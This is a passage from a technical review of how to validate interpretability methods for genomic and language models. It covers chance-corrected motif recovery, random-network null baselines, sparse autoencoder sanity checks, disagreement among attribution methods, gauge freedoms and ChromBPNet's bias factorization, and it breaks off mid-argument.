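The result is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect recovery. A raw score of 0.10 becomes −0.005 for the long motif and 0.07 for the short one.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, derive the same chance level and use the same correction. With inputs of 512 bases, they find that the chance level varies 3.6-fold across 268 transcription factors, from 0.012 to 0.043, only because the motifs differ in length. They also argue that random positions are too weak a baseline when researchers cut each input around a binding site, because an attribution that always pointed near the middle would beat them without using the DNA sequence. They estimate a chance level of 0.070 for CTCF from the observed start positions of motifs, compared with 0.039 from the formula.

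Han and Kim then trained their own classifiers for the five transcription factors that Zhou and colleagues had used to test attribution methods, and applied integrated gradients. Zhou and colleagues had treated CTCF and MAX as easy cases, GATA1 as a hard case because its motif is short, and SP1 and TBP as tests of whether the mix of bases distorts the scores.

| Factor | Raw recovery | Chance level (motif positions) | Corrected |
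|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 0.586 | 0.070 | 0.555 |
| GATA1 | 0.502 | 0.044 | 0.479 |
| MAX | 0.339 | 0.036 | 0.314 |
| TBP | 0.013 | 0.053 | −0.042 |
| SP1 | 0.009 | 0.048 | −0.041 |

Han and Kim conclude that the correction breaks up the original grouping, because GATA1 comes second and SP1 and TBP fall to chance. But GATA1 was already second in the raw scores, so the correction did not move it there. The correction mainly affects the bottom of the table, where a score of 0.013 might look like slight recovery but is lower than a blind guess would score. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it is inconsistent about whether some of these numbers come from its own models or from Zhou and colleagues' figures.

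How a score is corrected for chance also matters. Han and Kim read the original study's scores off a published plot and divided them by chance, which put both CTCF and MAX at about 15 times chance. But the raw recoveries were about 0.59 for CTCF and 0.31 for MAX, and subtracting chance instead leaves CTCF with nearly twice MAX's score. Subtraction is the better correction for measuring how much of the motif the attribution recovered.

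The formula gives only the average score of a blind guess, so it can't show whether a result is statistically significant. Motifs cluster in real genomes, which makes scores vary more than random placement suggests, and Han and Kim use shuffled sequences to test significance. They also found that recovery varied a lot between training runs. Across five runs, GATA1's corrected score ranged from 0.27 to 0.49, although the classifier's accuracy barely changed. GATA1's lead over MAX is therefore unreliable, but the three recovered factors are reliably ahead of the other two.

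For SP1 and TBP, the network may not have learned a motif for the attribution to find. A simple classifier that counted short strings of letters scored within about 0.09 of the full model at separating bound from unbound sequences for these two factors, while the gap for CTCF was 0.32. If counting short strings is almost enough, a network gains little by learning the motif, and an attribution that misses it may be describing the network correctly. Random DNA also scored higher than real binding sites for both factors, but this is weaker evidence because random DNA scored nearly as high as real sites for MAX, whose motif the attribution did recover.

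### The floor of a deletion curve

Deletion curves, which plot the masking test that Zhou and colleagues used, rely on a fully masked input giving a low prediction, so that prediction should be measured as a baseline. Han and Kim measured it and got 0.032 for MAX but 0.596 for CTCF, which is high enough for the classifier to call the masked input a binding site.

The CTCF curve fell from 0.676 to 0.555 after 32 positions were masked, then rose to 0.767 after 128, a quarter of the sequence. The classifier treated the masking symbol itself as evidence of binding, so the curve's shape shows little about whether the attribution was faithful. One extra run of the network is enough to detect this problem before drawing any curve.

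The same check works on a language model, which will also make some prediction for a prompt made entirely of mask or padding tokens. Masking text can also change how it is split into tokens, a problem Han and Kim met in DNA. One of their models, DNABERT-2, reads several letters as one token, and masking single letters breaks these tokens up. After 300 letters were masked, an input that had taken about 112 tokens took about 446, so part of any change in the prediction comes from the different tokenization. Masking whole tokens avoids this but makes it hard to compare curves from models with different tokenizers.

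### Probing a network that has learned nothing

No formula gives the chance level for most explanations of language models, so a researcher has to build a case with nothing to explain and analyse it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" brain regions. Their analysis, which was standard, tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis returns an explanation of a system known to contain nothing relevant.

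The paper's own example is a copy of BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and tested in every layer whether the main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were significant at the usual 5% level. About one in twenty unrelated correlations will pass that level by chance, and the researchers had deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests, which would be expected to remove these results. But a probe trained on the random activations also did better than guessing, and the correction doesn't help there, because the activations do carry information about the words.

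The paper's remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on $B$ random networks and count how many score at least as well as the real one:

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{random networks with a score}\ \ge\ \text{the real score}\}}{B+1}.$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is $1/21$, or about 0.048, so 20 can be enough to support a conclusion at the 5% level. The researchers used 100 in three probing experiments.

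In the sentiment experiment, probes on every layer of the pretrained BERT did far better than random guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The probes' accuracy was therefore weak evidence that BERT represents sentiment, though it could still do so, since the later layers did somewhat better than the random networks. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers may well contain this information, but much of it is already in the embeddings and remains after they pass through random layers.

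The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers increased it and were clearly ahead by the end of the network. The comparison with random networks supported a real finding but reduced its size, since much of the location information was already in the embeddings.

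A random network can't expose every problem. *Dead Salmons* sorts failures into four modes:

- Estimation error covers results that change with the seed or dataset, and missing corrections for multiple tests.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the chosen type fits the network poorly.
- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Estimand/claim mismatch covers cases such as the probe that finds a concept the network never uses.

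Null comparisons help mainly with the mismatch, while ordinary statistics help mainly with estimation error. Researchers can expose a poor fit by reporting how much the explanation fails to capture. Null comparisons do almost nothing about non-identifiability, because two rival explanations can beat a random network equally well.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

The same question arises for SAEs, whose features researchers often judge by how well a language model can describe them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomized versions of each model. One version replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals, another did this but kept the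 trained embeddings, and a third used the weights from before training. As a control, they used the trained model but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

As in OpenAI's work on GPT-2 XL, a language model described each sampled feature and then used the description on other text, here to judge whether the highlighted tokens were the right ones. In the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained one, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, which agrees with earlier work that distinguished trained from random single-layer networks.

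The result arises partly because a random network still gives each word a consistent vector. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active on one particular word, and such a feature is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas in trained networks the activity spread over more tokens in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things.

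Heap and colleagues acknowledge that one could argue the SAE was right about both the trained and the random network. A random network does a simple computation by passing on the structure of its input, and the SAE may describe that faithfully. This argument supports a narrow claim about what the activations contain. A high description score doesn't by itself show that the model learned a concept during training, because an untrained model can get one too.

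### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised the SAE instead. They began with artificial activations, for which they knew the true features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model.

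The results depended on how often each direction appeared. When all were equally common, three SAE designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the true directions. A fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of them. When some directions were much rarer than others, as researchers find in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the directions and the other three found 7–9%.

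An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features, because the same point can be described in many ways. For example, a house three miles east and one mile north of a town can be located just as exactly by its distances along the north-east and north-west directions. With 3,200 directions for 100 dimensions, an SAE can build each activation in very many ways, and its training doesn't reward it for picking the true one.

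The 7–9% figure gives a very rare feature the same weight as a very common one, and the SAEs recovered mainly the common ones. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for almost 60% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. The SAEs therefore did better on typical activations than the 7–9% suggests, but this doesn't help a researcher who uses an SAE to look for something rare.

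Korznikov and colleagues then used real activations from Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google. An SAE has an encoder, which decides which features are active, and a decoder, which stores a direction for each feature. They trained three restricted versions. The frozen-decoder SAE kept its directions random. The soft-frozen version let each direction move, but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more. The frozen-encoder SAE kept the patterns that activate each feature random, apart from a threshold. The table gives results for the BatchTopK design with about 160 active features. Probing measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept, and a score of 0.5 is chance. Causal editing swaps feature values to change one fact while leaving others alone, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it associates with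 Parisians.

| | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper's headline interpretability scores, again based on written descriptions of the features, are 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The corresponding scores are 0.69 and 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 for causal editing. If we treat the baseline as chance and apply the correction used for motifs, the trained SAE's 0.72 on probing becomes about 0.09.

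That calculation is unfavorable to the trained SAE because the headline comparison uses the best baseline for each test. No single handicapped SAE matched full training on everything. The frozen decoder did well at probing and poorly at editing, and the soft-frozen one did the reverse. Saying that the baselines match full training is fair for some comparisons in the repeated runs but too strong for most. Across two models and three layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

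The soft-frozen SAE could also have learned a good deal, so its high scores don't prove that a test rewards an SAE that has learned nothing. A direction that keeps 0.8 similarity to its random starting point still has a component of length $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$ that can point anywhere. It can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any target, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues infer that the SAE cannot be learning the true directions, because they calculate that a given true direction has practically no chance of lying within 0.8 similarity of any of the random starting points. That calculation doesn't rule out partial matches. The frozen-decoder and frozen-encoder versions are stricter baselines, although each still has one trained half.

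### How reliable the benchmarks are

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. One of his controls was a fully untrained SAE with a random encoder, a random decoder, and a threshold set so that it used as many features at a time as the trained SAE. It scored 0.69 on interpretability, against 0.79 for the trained SAE. With five features, it scored 0.74 against 0.86 on probing and 0.29 against 0.70 on causal editing. The trained SAE is clearly better, but the random SAE's scores are far enough above zero that someone who saw only those could take it for a weak but meaningful SAE. Together with Korznikov and colleagues' results, this suggests that the tests can detect whether an SAE has learned anything but are poor at measuring how much.

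Another of Chanin's controls kept a trained SAE but shuffled which direction belonged to which feature. Its interpretability and probing scores stayed the same, because both depend only on when a feature is active, but its causal editing score fell to 0.29. A high interpretability score therefore isn't evidence that adding a feature's direction will steer a model as intended.

Many published differences between SAEs are also close to the noise. Chanin ran each test five times on one SAE with different random seeds to work out how far apart two single-run scores must be for the difference to be reliable. For probing with one feature, the threshold was 0.035, slightly more than the gap between 0.72 and 0.69. For interpretability it was 0.016, but Chanin scored 1,000 features per run. Korznikov and colleagues scored 200, so their gap of 0.03 is less certain than that threshold suggests.

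Two of the tests gave misleading scores. Both remove the features most closely associated with a concept and measure the effect on a classifier. At some settings, their scores fell as the SAE trained. On artificial data, one of them (spurious correlation removal) gave an SAE built from the true features a lower score than 11 of 35 ordinary trained SAEs. Chanin recommends dropping both. Probing tracked the true quality of SAEs trained on artificial data fairly well. On SAEs trained on real language models, the most reliable test was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, but even it separated SAEs of similar design poorly.

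### What the weak scores leave open

People who use SAEs can reasonably reply that if a trained SAE and a crippled one get the same score, the test may be too weak to show the difference, and the trained features could still be meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues agree, and describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs.

TopK is the best evidence on the defenders' side, since it recovered nearly every true feature on one artificial dataset. On a second, where features were correlated as they probably are in real models, its average similarity to the true features was between 0.64 and 0.83, against 0.31 to 0.50 for the other designs. But on real activations, frozen versions of TopK stayed competitive with the trained one, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success on artificial data came from the simplified setup. TopK may instead find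 real features in Gemma that the tests don't detect. We can't yet tell which explanation is right, because nobody has a list of Gemma's true features.

An average over the whole dictionary is the wrong evidence for a claim about one feature. A researcher who claims that a feature represents legal language can search a frozen-encoder dictionary of the same size for its best "legal language" feature, then compare the two on held-out text and in editing experiments. The search matters because among 73,728 random features (the dictionary size Korznikov and colleagues used for Gemma), some will match almost any concept by luck. Each baseline took them about 12 hours to train on one GPU.

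## When attribution methods disagree

Two attribution methods can highlight different words in the same prompt and both beat a random baseline. A reader who has seen only one of the explanations has no reason to doubt it, so the next check is to run several methods, random seeds and baselines on the same prediction and compare the results. Because disagreement doesn't always mean that a method has failed, the reader also needs to know what can cause it.

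### Five methods on the same networks

Few genomics researchers make this comparison. For the survey that counted wet-lab experiments, Zhou and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash read 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025. In 86% of the papers, researchers used only one interpretation method. Nearly half relied on looking at the highlighted regions and judging whether they made sense. Most showed one to three successful examples, typically without mentioning how many others the researchers had examined or whether any had failed. One member of the team checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with Gemini 98% of the time. However, the search terms included "attention mechanism", which often refers to part of a network rather than a way of explaining it, so some of these papers may have had little interpretation to validate.

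The team then compared five methods on three networks, DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3 (NTv3), trained to predict the binding of CTCF, MAX, GATA1, SP1 and TBP. Three of the methods were *in silico* mutagenesis, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The fourth, LIME, randomly alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the network's responses. The fifth, the categorical Jacobian, measures how much changing one position shifts the network's predictions about every other position. Zhou and colleagues averaged these effects into one score per position.

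Zhou and colleagues ranked all positions in each sequence by the size of their scores and compared the rankings. The highest average rank correlation between any two methods was 0.373, for mutagenesis and LIME. Integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian had a correlation of −0.021. They also compared each method's top 20 positions using Jaccard similarity, the number of positions on both lists divided by the number on either. The highest value was 0.494, for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients.

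DeepLIFT and integrated gradients shared about 13 of their top 20 positions. Their Jaccard similarity was 0.494, and two lists of 20 that share 13 positions have a similarity of 13/27, or 0.48. Zhou and colleagues take 0.494 to mean that methods agree on fewer than half of the most important positions, but 13 of 20 is more than half. In a sequence of 512 bases, two random lists would share fewer than one position on average. Rank correlation over the whole sequence is also a harsh measure, because most positions lie outside any motif and their order may be noise. But the comparison used absolute scores, so two methods could match perfectly and still disagree about whether a base raises or lowers the prediction.

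The networks also differed in accuracy. On MAX sequences, DNABERT-2 reached only 0.587, compared with 0.885 for NTv3. Attributions from a network that has barely learned the task are hard to interpret, but Zhou and colleagues report low agreement for every network and factor, so DNABERT-2's poor accuracy on MAX doesn't explain the overall result.

To compare how faithful the methods were, they ran the masking test and its reverse, which starts from a fully masked input and restores the most important positions first. For NTv3's CTCF predictions, the predicted probability fell fastest when they masked the positions ranked highest by mutagenesis, followed by LIME and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients did best for most of the five factors, however, with large variation between sequences. The ranking of methods therefore depended on the factor. It also depends on how the network treats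 the masking symbol, which Han and Kim's CTCF classifier treated as evidence of binding.

Recovery of known binding sites varied as widely. For MAX and GATA1 on NTv3, the median overlap was between 0.2 and 0.4 for most methods, but the categorical Jacobian's overlap was near zero on GATA1. All five methods missed the motif on SP1 and TBP, as one would expect if the network had learned to count nucleotides instead.

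Zhou and colleagues propose reporting standards in three tiers, according to the effort involved.

| Effort | What researchers should do |
|---|---|
| Low (mandatory) | Apply at least three methods of different kinds and report how well they agree. Compare with random scores and shuffled sequences. Choose numerical criteria before looking at the explanations. Report results for all test cases, and explain how any examples were selected |
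| Moderate | Mask the top positions, or keep only those, and compare with random masking. Repeat for confident and uncertain predictions, different base compositions and different kinds of regulatory DNA |
| High | Sample laboratory targets from the whole range of scores, with positive and negative controls. Register the targets in advance and report every result |

Most of this takes little work and applies to language models with small changes. The weak part is the accompanying workflow, under which researchers stop if the methods strongly disagree, with no threshold for strong disagreement. On CTCF, the methods ranked positions very differently, yet on NTv3 every method had a median overlap above 0.5 with the known binding sites. A researcher who stopped because of the low rank correlations would have discarded useful attributions.

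### Gradients that point away from real DNA

Some of the disagreement has a mathematical cause. Because one-hot input is a single 1 and three 0s, the four numbers for a base always add up to 1. All sets of four non-negative numbers that add up to 1 form a flat surface called a simplex, and every training and test sequence lies on it. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, point out that nothing in the data determines what the network computes off this surface. For any number $k$, the functions

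$$f(x)\quad\text{and}\quad f(x)+k\,(x_A+x_C+x_G+x_T-1)$$

give the same prediction for every real sequence, because the bracket is zero. But their gradients differ by $k$ in all four entries.

The correction removes the part of the gradient that points straight off the simplex. That direction is $n=\tfrac12(1,1,1,1)$, so for a gradient $G$ at one position

$$G_{\text{corrected}}=G-(G\cdot n)\,n=G-\mu\,(1,1,1,1),\qquad \mu=\tfrac14\,(G_A+G_C+G_G+G_T).$$

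The correction subtracts the average of the gradient's four entries from each entry. Suppose the gradient is $(2.1,\,1.9,\,2.0,\,2.0)$ and the sequence has an A at this position. Gradient times input gives the A a score of 2.1, which makes it look very important. The average is 2.0, so the corrected gradient is $(0.1,\,-0.1,\,0,\,0)$ and the score falls to 0.1. The predicted effect of a mutation from A to C doesn't change, since $1.9-2.1$ and $-0.1-0.1$ are both −0.2.

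In the example, the original gradient makes an angle of about 88° with the simplex. Majdandzic and colleagues measured this angle in networks trained on artificial sequences with planted motifs. It exceeded 30° at roughly 20–40% of positions and 60° at 5–15%. The correction consistently brought the attribution maps closer to the planted motifs, for both plain and integrated gradients. On real data, the researchers mostly judged the improvement by eye. Mutagenesis needs no correction because it runs the network only on valid sequences.

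Whether integrated gradients needs the correction depends on its baseline. With an all-zeros baseline, which Majdandzic and colleagues used, the four differences between a real base and the baseline add up to 1, so the off-simplex part of the gradient enters the score. If the baseline is a shuffled sequence or a set of base frequencies, the differences add up to 0, and the off-simplex part cancels when we sum the scores over the four letters. Two researchers who choose different baselines could therefore apply the same method to the same network and get different amounts of noise.

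The correction doesn't remove all the arbitrary gradients that gaps in the data allow. *Representable but Unlearned* (2026) considers an RNA dataset in which one position is always G. A network could add $\theta x_A$ at that position for any number $\theta$ without changing a prediction on the data. The corrected gradient there would be $\theta\,(\tfrac34,-\tfrac14,-\tfrac14,-\tfrac14)$, which is arbitrary because $\theta$ is. The data never vary in this direction, but it lies along the simplex, so subtracting the average doesn't remove it.

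### Different parameters, same function

A gauge freedom is a way to change a model's parameters without changing any of its predictions. In *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain how to interpret models that have such freedoms. The simplest example is an additive model, which starts from a constant and adds one number for the letter at each position. If we add 2 to the numbers for all four letters at one position and subtract 2 from the constant, every prediction stays the same. To make the numbers meaningful, researchers fix the gauge by imposing an extra rule. The zero-sum gauge requires the four numbers at each position to add up to zero, while the wild-type gauge sets the numbers for the letters of a chosen reference sequence to zero.

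The gradient from the example can serve as a model with one position:

| Version | Constant | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Zero-sum gauge | 2.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wild-type gauge, reference A | 2.1 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Wild-type gauge, reference C | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All four versions predict 2.1 for A and 1.9 for C. The simplex correction gives the zero-sum row, and mutagenesis of a sequence with an A gives the row with reference A. The score for A is 2.1, 0.1, 0 or 0.2 depending on the row, and none is an error. The difference between any two letters at the same position is the same in every row, so it is safe to compare across methods.

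Gauge freedoms also affect claims about interactions. *Symmetry, gauge freedoms, and the interpretability of sequence-function relationships* explains that in standard protein models that score pairs of amino acids, one can change any interaction parameter and adjust others to compensate without changing any prediction. A large parameter may therefore be a side effect of how the model was fitted rather than evidence of a strong interaction. Nagai and colleagues recommend gauge fixing to separate the contributions of single letters from those of interactions.

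### Choosing the output and the baseline in a language model

The simplex correction doesn't transfer directly to language model inputs. A vocabulary usually has many more tokens than an embedding has dimensions, so the embeddings generally don't lie on a shared flat surface, and there is no perpendicular part of the gradient to remove. Gradients can still point to places where no token lies.

The output of a language model, however, has an exact gauge freedom. The model turns its logits $z$ into probabilities by

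$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that this number can be any function of the input. The gradient of a single logit can therefore take almost any form without changing the probabilities.

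Suppose that in "The Colosseum is in", the word "The" raises every logit by 3. An attribution for the logit of "Rome" would give "The" a score of 3, although the word has no effect on what the model predicts. The 3 cancels if we instead explain the log-probability of "Rome", or the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". A researcher who uses a difference has to choose the alternative, because "Rome" minus "Paris" concerns the choice of city, while "Rome" minus "the" also involves the model's expectation that a name comes next. Genomicists face a similar choice when a network predicts a whole track, and Nagai and colleagues warn that how researchers reduce the track to a single number can strongly affect the attributions.

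The choice of baseline also affects what an attribution explains. *Enhanced Integrated Gradients*, a paper on models of RNA splicing, likens using a baseline to the way people assign blame, by looking for what is present in one case and absent in another. With "The Louvre is in" as the baseline, integrated gradients gives "is in" a score of exactly zero, because those words are the same in both prompts. With zero embeddings as the baseline, "is in" can get a large score for making the model expect a place. Comparing methods is informative only if they explain the same output relative to the same baseline.

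### Features that depend on the seed

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can learn different features even when only their random initialization differs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 features, on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order. They paired features across the two SAEs to maximize total similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

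Even with nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. It was lower for the TopK design than for older designs trained with a different sparsity penalty. Earlier studies that reported over 90% overlap had used an older design and smaller dictionaries.

Unshared features often looked meaningful. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair as an illustration, and shared features had better descriptions on average. But someone who studied only the second SAE would miss the citation feature, so the absence of a "deception" feature from an SAE is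 weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear with a new seed. The average probability was about 0.75 under a looser test that compared only decoder directions. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing unstable features did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for the unstable features' lower activity. Unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words or to punctuation.

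Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different seeds lay in much the same region of activation space. The SAEs seem to divide up that region differently. This resembles a gauge freedom, where different coordinates describe the same thing, although SAEs with different seeds don't reproduce the activations in exactly the same way. A claim about the region may therefore hold across seeds even if a claim about one direction in it does not. A researcher can find out which kind of claim she can make by training a few more SAEs and looking for the feature again.

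### Many circuits for one behaviour

Circuits have a worse version of the same problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate that fitted its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

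Some of these conflict in substance. One can compute XOR as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and the two recipes have different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, choosing two recipes and then searching for neurons that carried out the steps. Neurons counted as a match only if they responded correctly when the researchers swapped in their activations from another input. Even with this stricter test, the researchers found 159 perfect matches, including some for each recipe.

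As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. No network in the experiment had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates.

It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. XOR has only four inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail, whereas a researcher can test a language-model circuit on thousands of prompts. Many of the 85 circuits may also differ only by a neuron that contributes little. But language models have far more components that can be combined into circuits, and nobody can list all of those circuits to check them. Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

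They also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. If a circuit is meant to predict or control a behaviour, any circuit that does so may be good enough. But a second circuit that works equally well would refute a safety claim such as "the model uses these components and no others". A researcher who publishes a circuit to support such a claim should repeat the search with other seeds and thresholds and report any competing circuits.

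### What agreement proves

Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods share an assumption. For example, mutagenesis and gradient times input both give misleading zero scores to each input of $a+b-ab$. SAEs can also agree for a reason unrelated to the model. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection had started from the same random seed. They suspect the shared seed explains why an earlier study could match features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

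Formal guarantees don't settle which method to believe. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem about methods that satisfy completeness and are also linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of the scores for each. The theorem shows that such a method can fail to beat random guessing at predicting how a model responds to small changes in its input. Integrated gradients has both properties. Several methods that satisfy the same axioms could therefore fail together.

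Methods can also disagree because they measure different things, even when each is correct. The categorical Jacobian measures how positions in a sequence depend on one another, so there was little reason to expect it to match an attribution of the binding prediction. Before treating a disagreement as a fault, researchers should apply the methods to the same output with the same baseline and compare the results in the same gauge. They should also measure how much a single method's results vary when they retrain the network. Han and Kim's recovery scores for GATA1 varied so much between training runs that a difference of 0.1 between two methods on that factor would mean little.

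If methods still disagree, where they disagree can be informative. Arora and colleagues ranked the attention heads and MLP blocks of four language models by their importance for tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Their method learns a ranking by repeatedly keeping a random number of components and replacing the rest with their values from another prompt. They compared it with methods that replace one component at a time, methods based on gradients and other trained rankings. The better-performing methods gave similar rankings, but they all used the same pairs of prompts, so they might not agree on other pairs. The weaker gradient methods differed clearly from the better ones on MLP blocks but not on attention heads, so gradient rankings, which take little compute, are easier to trust for heads than for MLPs.

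## Separating known biases from the signal

Comparing attribution methods can't expose a bias the network has learned, because every faithful method will highlight it. For example, if a network has learned Tn5's cutting preference from ATAC-seq data, several good methods may all highlight that preference. If researchers know the source of such a bias and can measure it on its own, they can model it separately, freeze that model and train a second one to learn only what is left. This is called bias factorization, and its best-developed example is ChromBPNet, a model of DNA accessibility.

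### False motifs from a cutting enzyme

Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025), in *ChromBPNet*, began with a network that had no bias correction. It reads 2,114 bases and predicts, for the middle 1,000, the total number of cuts (the count) and the share of cuts at each position (the profile). They trained one copy on ATAC-seq and another on DNase-seq, which measures accessibility with a different enzyme, DNase I. In K562, a leukaemia cell line, predicted and measured counts correlated at about 0.7 on chromosomes held out of training. The predicted profiles came close to the best agreement that the noise in the data allows.

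The researchers then applied DeepLIFT to 30,000 accessible sites, for each output separately. They passed the scores to TF-MoDISco, a program that collects high-scoring stretches of DNA and groups similar ones into motifs. The count attributions gave motifs of transcription factors known to open chromatin in these cells, including CTCF, SP1 and the GATA family. In the profile attributions, real motifs were rarer and distorted. Several other motifs matched no known factor, and the most prominent of these looked like the sequence Tn5 preferentially cuts. The DNase-seq network had only one false motif of this kind, with a weaker effect.

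DeepLIFT had described the network correctly, since Tn5's preference does help to predict where the cuts fall. The preference affects the positions of the cuts much more than their number, so a biologist who explained only the predicted counts would not have noticed it. Whether an attribution needs correcting can therefore depend on which of the network's outputs it explains.

### Training a second network on what is left

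Pampari and colleagues first trained a small network, the bias model, to capture the cutting preference of the enzyme Tn5. They trained it on closed background DNA with few reads, where transcription factors have little influence and the scattered cuts mostly reflect Tn5's preference. The bias model has 128 pattern detectors per layer, compared with 512 in the main network, and sees roughly 80 bases around each position instead of about 1,000.

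A bias model can learn real motifs by accident, because some background regions are weakly accessible and have transcription factors bound to them. The researchers therefore ran DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco on the trained bias model. If a known motif appeared, they lowered the limit on how many reads a background region could have and trained the model again. They stopped when only enzyme-like patterns remained.

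They then froze the bias model and rescaled its output, because accessible sites have many more reads than the background it had learned from. Finally they trained the large network together with the frozen one. Cakmakci and Li (2026), in *DNA-aware evaluation and debiasing of sequence-to-function models*, state the rule that combines the two. The profile logits add, and the counts combine by a function called log-sum-exp. If $b_i$ and $r_i$ are the logits of the bias model and the large network at position $i$, and $n_b$ and $n_r$ are their predicted counts, then

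$$p_i=\frac{e^{b_i+r_i}}{\sum_j e^{b_j+r_j}},\qquad \log n=\log\left(e^{\log n_b}+e^{\log n_r}\right).$$

The first formula multiplies the two profiles position by position and rescales the result to add up to 1. The second adds the counts, so predictions of 20 and 180 cuts combine to 200.

Suppose a region has three positions. Tn5 strongly prefers to cut at the first, and the open chromatin beside a bound protein favours cuts at the third. The bias logits are $(2,0,0)$ and the large network's are $(0,0,1)$, which add up to $(2,0,1)$. The softmax turns this into $(0.67,\,0.09,\,0.24)$, so the enzyme's preference dominates the profile. To correct for this, the researchers remove the bias model and use only the large network. Its logits alone give $(0.21,\,0.21,\,0.58)$, with most of the cuts at the third position.

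Training does not push the large network to learn the enzyme's preference, because the training signal for each of its profile logits is proportional to the observed share of cuts minus the share the combined model predicts. This signal is zero where the frozen model already accounts for the profile.

Prediction accuracy, however, cannot show whether the division between the two models is right. Any quantity can move from one set of logits to the other without changing the sum:

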